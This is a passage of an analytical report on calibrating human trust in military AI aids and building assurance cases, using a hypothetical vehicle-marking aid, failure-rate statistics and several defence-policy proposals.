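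In *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust calibration while people use an AI system, researchers classified each step of a session as over-trust, under-trust or well calibrated. Of 144 steps in hiring, financial and legal scenarios, 55 were over-trust, 48 were under-trust and 41 were well calibrated. Experts were well calibrated on 35 of their 84 steps (42%), compared with 6 of 60 (10%) for non-experts. Non-experts in the financial scenario did worst, with 20 of 27 steps in over-trust and none well calibrated.

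In the hiring scenario, however, experts over-trusted the system more often than non-experts did, on 44% of their steps compared with 33%. The counts of under-trust are inflated because every session starts in under-trust by design, whatever the participant thinks. The 144 steps also provide less information than 144 people would, because each person contributes several steps. The results are better evidence that calibration varies with the task and the user than of how common over-trust is.

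The testbed's categories also depend on the thresholds the researchers set, which differed between scenarios. Counting accepted errors, as in the table of dusty patches, avoids this problem but requires images whose contents the testers already know.

### Whether explanations help

One way to improve calibration is to tell operators more about the system. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends developing explanations that help operators calibrate their trust, but notes that CDAO knows of no off-the-shelf way to measure how well explanations work. The guidebook advises testers to measure how explanations affect decisions and mission performance.

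Simple numbers seem to help people tell a better system from a worse one. In the baseline test of *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 participants saw percentage estimates for two machine-learning models and rated how far they trusted each. On average, they rated their trust in the second model, the better one according to the estimates, 0.58 points higher, with an effect size of about 0.7. If the individual differences followed a normal curve, roughly three in four participants would have ranked the models in the right order.

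This shows that trust moved in the right direction, but not that it moved far enough, because a rating scale does not specify how much trust a given percentage deserves. The baseline also did not test whether explanations add anything to the numbers.

Razin and Alexander call it a myth that more transparency automatically brings more trust. They cite research in which explanations added to operators' workload and led to confusion and under-trust, and in which oversimplified explanations led to both too much trust and too little. According to work they cite by Buçinca and colleagues, users tend to form a general impression of the AI and decide from that whether to trust it, although designers often assume that users will examine each explanation critically.

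If people respond this way, an explanation could raise trust and worsen results. Suppose the analyst accepts the aid's answer for 80% of patches in clear air and 40% in dust, and judges the others herself. At the accuracies given earlier, she is right 78% of the time. The developer then adds highlighted pixels to every box. The highlights look convincing whether the box is right or wrong, so she now accepts the aid's answer for 95% of patches in clear air and 75% in dust. Her accuracy falls to 76.5% because the extra errors in dust outweigh the gains in clear air, though a trust questionnaire would probably record an improvement.

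An experiment on explanations therefore has to include cases where the AI is wrong, and compare how often people accept its right and wrong answers with and without the explanation. A good explanation widens the gap between the two rates, while one that raises both equally only makes the system more persuasive.

### Sandia's maturity model

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons and other national security matters, has tried to summarise what users need to know about an AI system in a single grid. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) scores a system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions for a particular task. Level 1 means that nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps users, level 2 that basic steps have been taken, level 3 that the work is systematic, and level 4 that it is comprehensive and takes account of the people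 using the system.

An expert who knows the system scores each dimension separately. The system gets the highest level whose criteria it fully meets, so strength on one criterion cannot make up for a gap in another. Steinmetz and colleagues give the examples of a nonproliferation analyst who asks ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, questions about nuclear science, and a seismologist who uses a set of models called PhaseNet to pick out earthquake signals in Italian data.

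| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance characterisation** | 2 | 3 | ChatGPT had results on general science benchmarks; PhaseNet had results on the actual task, with a margin of uncertainty |
| **Bias and robustness** | 2 | 1 | Nobody had measured PhaseNet's robustness |
| **Transparency** | 1 | 2 | ChatGPT's internal parameters are private |
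| **Safety and security** | 2 | 1 | PhaseNet had no guardrails or security measures |
| **Usability** | 3 | 1 | PhaseNet's users have to write code |

The grid shows that ChatGPT was far better known and easier to use, but hardly anyone had tested it on nuclear science, for which there was one public set of 100 questions. A user who trusted it because of its general reputation would have been extrapolating from other tasks.

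However, the scores are easy to misread. A high score for performance characterisation means that people know how well the system performs, not that it performs well. An aid that reliably finds 35 of every 100 vehicles in dust could reach level 4 if testers had measured every relevant aspect of its performance, including how analysts do with it, while one that finds 85 might get level 2 because nobody has tested it on the exact task. Steinmetz and colleagues make this point and recommend showing performance figures alongside the grid. But the safety row partly measures how secure the system is, so a 3 can mean that people know a lot about the system in one row and that the system itself is good in another.

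They also acknowledge that some criteria are subjective and that a system needs a new score for each task. The most relevant criterion for the drone analyst is at level 3 of bias and robustness, which requires developers to tell users the conditions in which they should and should not use the system. Access to a model's internal parameters would help her much less, though ChatGPT scored one level lower for not providing it.

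Steinmetz and colleagues found the model very useful in conversations between developers and users, but they do not report testing whether it calibrates anyone's trust. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. One group of analysts could see the aid's scores on the grid, while another saw only a note that the aid is right 90% of the time in clear air and 60% in dust. Testers could then count how many wrong boxes each group accepted, and the group given the note might well accept fewer.

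## How confusing the two weakens an assurance case

The official who authorises the vehicle-marking aid won't be there when analysts use it, so they have to decide in advance, usually from a written argument. Even if all its evidence is sound, the argument can fail because the claim is about the aid but the evidence is about people's trust in it, or the other way round.

### The parts of an assurance case

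NIST's computer-security glossary includes a definition of *assurance case* with four parts: a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, the underlying evidence, and explicit assumptions. A large case divides the top-level claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

"The aid is trustworthy" is too vague to serve as the claim. *Trustworthiness and Assurance* (McEvilley and Winstead, 2023) uses a standard definition of a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits a clearly defined property, and the uncertainty about it, for a stated time and under stated conditions.

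The glossary definition leaves out the person to be convinced, but judging how much evidence is enough requires knowing who will act on it and what is at stake. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes an assurance case as a way to communicate confidence, often to a third party who must approve the system.

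A short case for the aid, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part | The case for the vehicle-marking aid |
|---|---|
| **Person to be convinced** | The official who authorises the aid for one brigade |
| **Claim** | When the brigade's analysts use version 4 on images of open ground in clear daylight this year, their reports will include at least 90% of the vehicles (confidence: at least 90%) |
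| **Argument** | The aid marks at least 94% of the vehicles, and the analysts report at least 97% of those it marks, so their reports include at least 0.94 × 0.97, or about 91% |
| **Evidence about the aid** | On representative images, it marked 1,900 of 2,000 vehicles |
| **Evidence about the analysts** | At the end of ordinary shifts, they reported 985 of 1,000 vehicles that the aid had marked |
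| **Assumptions** | Nobody retrains the aid or changes the camera, the enemy's vehicles look much the same as in the test, and analysts switch the aid off outside the stated conditions |

The argument uses 94% and 97%, not the measured 95% and 98.5%, to allow for luck in the samples. Each lower figure has at most a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so the official can be at least 90% confident in both together. A full case would also need claims about false reports, security and much else.

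According to McEvilley and Winstead, evidence can justify confidence that a claim is true or that it is false, or it can be too weak to support either conclusion. All three might apply to the aid. Tests support the claim in clear air and refute a similar claim for dust. Nobody has tested the aid over snow, so the official has no grounds for either conclusion there. To avoid treating a lack of reported failures as evidence that the system works, testers have to look for failures. The UK government's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* recommends trying to make the system misbehave as well as gathering evidence in its favour.

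The Department of Defense (2025) has started to recommend arguments of this kind, listing them among its acquisition and test practices in a guidebook on testing autonomous systems. Jin and Kapusta (2025) have written a framework meant to help the department field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks or "undermining stakeholder trust". Catching risks and keeping stakeholders' trust are separate aims, and evidence for one can easily end up being used to support the other.

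### Operators trust it, so it is trustworthy

Suppose the contractor replaces the test on 2,000 vehicles with a survey in which analysts say they trust the aid. The conclusion then depends on the unstated premise that if the aid were missing many vehicles, the analysts would have noticed and trusted it less.

That is plausible for some failures. Razin and Alexander cite research in which users could not at first establish trust in a system that performed below a threshold of 70% to 85%, depending on the task. High scores from new users therefore suggest that the aid does not perform very badly at what they can see it do. But analysts seldom see the vehicles it misses. Razin and Alexander add that once people trust a system, their trust may survive obvious mistakes, as with the robots in the simulated emergencies, and may extend to things they have never seen the system do.

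Testers could check the premise during a training exercise by giving half the analysts the normal aid and half a version that misses 40 vehicles in 100 instead of 5. If both groups gave similar trust scores after a week, the survey would be useless for detecting missed vehicles. If the second group's scores fell sharply, the survey might help testers notice when the aid is missing more vehicles. Even then, testers who can run this experiment already have images with known contents, so they could count the misses directly instead.

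### It is trustworthy, so operators will use it well

Suppose the contractor has excellent results for the aid but leaves out the trial with analysts. Under Tate's definition, a system is trustworthy only if its intended users dependably use it correctly. The conclusion would follow if the aid were trustworthy in this sense, but results for the aid alone couldn't show that it was. If "trustworthy" refers only to the aid's performance, the case also needs the premise that these analysts, at work, will rely on the aid where it does better than they would and not elsewhere.

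This premise can be false, as it was for Tate's medical-imaging aids, which helped physicians in experiments but not in clinics. Improving the system can even make the premise less likely to be true. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to systems that rarely fail.

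Suppose the aid marks 80 of every 100 vehicles. The analysts know it misses many, so they search carefully and find half of the remaining 20. Their reports therefore include 90. The developer then improves the aid until it marks 88. The analysts search less carefully and find only a tenth of the other 12, so their reports include about 89, one fewer than before the improvement.

Training or the design of the task might prevent this by keeping the analysts searching. Testers could find out by running the controlled comparison used to measure automation bias, with ordinary analysts and over enough shifts for habits to form. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that human monitoring must remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. A one-hour demonstration with fresh volunteers would show little about how well analysts monitor the system under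 those conditions.

McEvilley and Winstead propose stating explicitly how much trust people will place in a system, so that engineers know how much trustworthiness they have to demonstrate. For example, if analysts will stop searching outside the boxes, the assurance case should include that assumption.

### It has every listed characteristic, so it is trustworthy for this mission

A contractor using NIST's framework might show separately that the aid has each of the seven characteristics. To conclude that the aid is fit for the mission, the official must also accept that the list covers everything the mission needs, and that the aid has all the characteristics at once, to a sufficient degree, in mission conditions.

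Suppose one team tests the aid on images straight from the camera and finds that it detects 95 of every 100 vehicles. Another team approves an encrypted link that has to compress the images heavily. With the link switched on, the aid detects only 80. Both teams did their work correctly, but neither tested the aid with the link on, which is how the brigade will use it.

Tate says engineers have traditionally made separate arguments for safety, cybersecurity, robustness and other qualities. He thinks this is reasonable for toasters or telephones, but that in a self-driving car the same features affect all of these qualities. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, a model's sensitivity to small input changes likewise affects safety certification, airworthiness and the review of autonomous weapons. Courtney points out that the Pentagon's operational tests and its new security requirements are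 still handled separately, so a system could do well in its performance tests and remain vulnerable to deliberate attack.

Small gaps in each characteristic also add up. If each of the seven characteristics holds on 95% of missions, all seven hold at once on between 65% and 95% of missions, depending on how often the failures coincide. An official who saw seven scores of 95% might easily expect all seven to hold on 95% of missions.

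McEvilley and Winstead describe an approach that bases confidence in the whole system on confidence in its parts and in how they fit together. For the aid, confidence in how the parts fit together requires testing the complete system, including the link, on images from the mission. The testers also need to list the ways the mission could go wrong, because NIST's list may not have a separate heading for some of them. For example, accurate and secure boxes are still useless if they arrive after the convoy has driven away.

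### It was built by good practice, so it performs

Some assurance cases rest on evidence of how the developer worked, such as careful data collection, thorough reviews and full documentation. This evidence gives the official a reason to trust the developer. It is a reason to expect the aid to perform well only if teams that work this way usually build aids that perform well on similar jobs.

A track record could supply that premise. The Department of Defense accepts that development processes might help to assure "at least a subset of stakeholders", depending on the details of the programme and the participants' history. Suppose 18 of the developer's last 20 image classifiers met their targets. That is a good reason to be hopeful about the next one, but the two that failed went through the same process, so only a test can show whether the new aid meets its targets. MITRE's checklist metric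 does not yet have such a record.

For a few claims, however, process evidence is the best available. If an enemy planted images in the training data so that the aid ignored any truck with a certain mark on its roof, a test on 10,000 ordinary images would probably miss the problem. Records of who handled the data, and checks on whether anyone altered it, would be more informative. So the official should ask which failure each piece of process evidence makes less likely.

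### Three hundred trials and forty operators

Suppose the brigade will take the aid into dusty areas only if it reliably hides its boxes in dust and warns the analyst to search by eye. Testers test this warning once on each of 300 flights, chosen to represent the dust the brigade will meet. The warning works every time.

If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is

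0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A warning that failed at least 1% of the time would therefore produce such a failure-free run less than 5% of the time, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 ÷ n at the same confidence.

The contractor also surveys 40 operators, whose average trust in the warning is 6.2 out of 7.

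| Evidence | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 operators' trust scores alone | None |
| 300 trials, no failures | 1.0% |
| 300 trials, no failures, plus the trust scores | 1.0% |
| 300 trials, one failure | 1.6% |
| 3,000 trials, no failures | 0.1% |

The scores don't change the bound because they contain no trials. They may still measure the operators' trust quite precisely. If the individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the average for all operators like these is probably between 5.9 and 6.5. McEvilley and Winstead judge evidence by its accuracy, credibility, precision, relevance and quantity, and this survey could do well on everything except relevance.

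The 300 trials have their own weaknesses. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a system that fails in 10% of tests overall but might fail every time in poor visibility. If only 30 of the 300 flights flew through heavy dust, the bound for heavy dust is 9.5%. The trials must also be independent. If the testers took 30 images from each of ten flights, and the warning tends to work or fail for a whole flight, they have only about ten independent trials and a bound of 26%. Random sampling also doesn't protect against an enemy who discovers a kind of smoke that the warning never recognises, so testers have reason to search for such cases deliberately.

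The trust score can support other claims. It is reasonable evidence that operators are willing to use the warning, at least when they have seen it in action. If testers collect scores separately for light and heavy dust, they can check whether trust falls where performance does, which is relevant to how well people will use the aid. A low score can also give testers a useful problem to investigate. Razin and Alexander describe a system that performs a task with 93% accuracy when the operator needs something else. The vehicle aid might, for instance, mark every tractor correctly for analysts who only want military trucks. Testers who scored it against their own labels would not notice the problem, but the analysts would soon complain.

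Operators may also have watched the warning work. If each of the 40 had seen it operate correctly 50 times, and would have known about any failure, they would have seen 2,000 successful trials between them. That would give a bound of about 0.15%, provided the occasions were independent and representative. The evidence would then be those 2,000 occasions, so the testers should record them instead of asking for a rating out of seven.

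High trust in an untested warning could do harm, because operators who rely on it may stop watching for dust themselves. McEvilley and Winstead quote the security engineer Sami Saydjari, who calls protective functions without assurance "veneer security" and says they can increase risk.

### Why trust cannot be "built in"

Tate thinks companies are wrong when they promise, as they often do, to build trust into their products. One example Tate quotes is a chief technology officer at GE Digital, who wrote in 2019 that none of the potential of intelligent systems matters "unless you have built-in trust". A manufacturer can build durability into a garment or accuracy into a watch because those are attributes of the product, whereas trust belongs to other people. There are several kinds of trust, and each takes deliberate work beyond design and testing, such as training operators, letting them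 get used to the system, and presenting evidence in a form that suits the person who needs it. Tate adds that no known design method can produce the right trust in advance, and that developers will often have to work out how to produce it by trial and error with customers and users.

The argument works against any promise that a design will guarantee trust, but it is less convincing as a claim that design contributes only a little. A clear dust warning is part of the product, and it may improve an analyst's calibration more than a week of lectures. Tate more or less grants this when he says that problems with how people and machines work together generally can't be solved by adjusting the training or the interface after delivery. Developers can build in features that make well-placed trust more likely.

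Tate's other point is that different people need different arguments. He criticises a report that called for testing to "build trust" with both commanders and operators, because their needs are so different. For the vehicle aid, the arguments might differ like this:

| Person | Decision | What the argument must provide |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Whether to accept these boxes now | A sense of where the aid fails, from training, practice with feedback, and warnings on the screen |
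| **Authorising official** | Whether the brigade may use the aid | Test counts, a trial with ordinary analysts, stated assumptions, and a level of confidence that suits the risk |
| **The public** | Whether to accept the use of such aids | Reasons to believe that the aid serves national security within acceptable ethical limits |

A document that satisfied an official would be nearly useless to an analyst with four seconds per image, and evidence that reassures the public may be irrelevant to an official. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate notes that this meant nothing to regulators but might well have affected the public's view. It was evidence that people close to the airline trusted the aircraft. To conclude from it that the aircraft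 was safe, one would also have to assume that those people would have known if it wasn't.

All these arguments should rest on the same facts. A public account of the aid can leave out confidence intervals, but if it also leaves out the dust, it may produce trust that the aid doesn't deserve. Tate accepts that the public's emotional needs matter as well as its need for information. It is therefore important to distinguish arguments that give people good reasons for trust from those that merely persuade them.

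### Testing the system together with its users

Razin and Alexander insist on the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. When they say in the same paper that the two "cannot be tested separately from their users and other stakeholders", they are making a point about how to test them.

The case for it is strong. They describe trustworthiness as essentially how well a system lets people accomplish their goals, so testers who ignore the users may measure how well the system does the wrong job, as with the tractors. The aid's effect on a mission also depends on habits that analysts form over weeks. Some systems keep learning after delivery, and people's trust changes too, so one test before fielding isn't enough.

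Their approach directly corrects the assumption that operators will use a good system well. It also helps with the list of characteristics, because a realistic trial with users brings them together. It does not support inferring trustworthiness from trust, which they reject using the Patriot case. They would not accept good practice as sufficient either, since they say that existing work on system quality cannot by itself guarantee or assess trust.

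Taken literally, though, the view is too strong, because testers also need to test the aid on its own. They can establish without an analyst that it marked 1,900 of 2,000 vehicles. If analysts using the aid report only 89 vehicles in 100, the joint result doesn't show whether to retrain the aid or the analysts. A computer can also run the aid on 10,000 images overnight, whereas a trial with analysts takes them away from their work. The results from the aid alone then help testers choose which images to show the analysts. Only the claim about the mission requires the joint trial.

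### Making the operator's trust the decisive standard

*Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) goes further, arguing that the Pentagon should make "operator-defined trust" the decisive standard for its AI systems. Plummer, a former Army officer who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to require an assessment of operator trust before a system enters production or deployment. He would also let the head of CDAO hold back programmes in which operators lack confidence.

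He complains that the Pentagon favours whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a review. Engineers would define trustworthiness as technical assurance, lawyers would define it as explainability and human control, and either group could approve a system that nobody wants in combat. He mentions radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field. A system that nobody uses also has no value, however well it tested. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, says that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried several times to automate the planning of air operations. None of the tools became part of the system that military planners use. Anecdotally, one of the main concerns was that operators did not understand or trust the plans.

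Plummer offers four questions for measuring operator-defined trust, which ask whether the system works with poor or interrupted communications, whether it reduces mental effort, whether people can connect it to other command-post systems without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully. These are good questions, but all four are about what the system does, and engineers could test each of them, preferably with operators taking part. On this reading, Plummer is sensibly proposing that operators set the requirements for trustworthiness.

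He also writes that under the operators' definition, trustworthiness is "measured by adoption and diffusion", and that decisions should depend on whether operators trust a system enough to use it under pressure. This would make it policy to infer trustworthiness from trust. A brigade that liked the vehicle aid would pass it through the gate even though it missed trucks in dust. Widespread adoption also wouldn't show that the aid was being used well.

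Plummer's proposal works much better against the other two inferences. Operators in a field exercise would soon discover that a fully accredited system is useless on a slow link, or that a model development process has produced something unusable. He also says the assessment should be weighed against cybersecurity and operational testing, so it wouldn't be the only check.

It would be safer if low trust could delay a system until testers found out why, but high trust could never make up for a failed or missing test. Critics would then have encountered the DARPA tools much earlier, and the dust problem would still have stopped the vehicle aid.

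The operator's judgement deserves more weight for some systems than for others. Pfaff considers reliability a fair standard for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, because somebody can in principle check each answer. Plans are harder to judge by their results, since the best available plan may still fail and a poorly reasoned one may succeed. Testers can't run 300 trials without failure unless they agree on what counts as a failure. They could instead have experienced planners compare plans without knowing which came from the AI, and then play them out in war games. This would use the operators' expertise while keeping their opinion of the AI from affecting the scores.

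### Different thresholds in different services

Even a case that avoids all four inferences may satisfy one official and not another. Courtney reported in April 2026 that each US military service sets its own threshold for sufficient evidence in an assurance case. The services differ in the statistical methods they accept, the sample sizes they require and the attacks they expect testers to simulate, even when the risk is comparable. They all follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), but each applies it through its own institutions.

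Courtney's example is an AI system that the Air Force has certified to predict when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start from the beginning and would not even have to read the Air Force's case. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, cites no survey or document for the finding, so it is better evidence of how the problem looks from inside the acquisition system than of how far the thresholds differ.

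Even with shared definitions, two services can require different amounts of evidence. Suppose they define reliability identically and agree on what counts as a failure. One wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, which takes 299 trials without a failure. The other wants 99% confidence that it is below 0.1%, which takes 4,603. A system could satisfy the first service with less than a tenth of the trials the second requires. A shared format wouldn't help much either. The assurance-case part of ISO/IEC's international standard *Systems and software engineering* specifies what a case must contain but places no requirements on the quality of the contents.

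Shared definitions would still be useful because they let one service reuse another's results. If both services define failure the same way, the second can check that the 299 trials represent its own conditions, accept them, and run the rest. If their definitions differ, it may have to discard the trials.

Thresholds should vary. Courtney accepts that a sonar classifier and an aerial tracker need different cases, and a service that would lose a ship if a system failed can reasonably ask for more evidence than one that would lose an hour. The problem arises when services make different demands for the same risk without explaining why. Courtney proposes a joint board with three tiers. Low-risk office software would get automated checks within 72 hours. Mission-support systems that one service had certified would get a 15-day review by the others. Safety-critical systems would need a full assurance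 case under joint authority.

Much would depend on how the board sorted uses into tiers, as the vehicle aid shows. Courtney puts aids to intelligence analysis in the middle tier and targeting in the top one. The aid belongs in the middle tier if the analysts' reports only help a commander understand traffic on a road, but the same software belongs in the top tier if those reports supply targets for air strikes. The board would have to classify each use of the aid and check from time to time whether the brigade had started using it for anything else.
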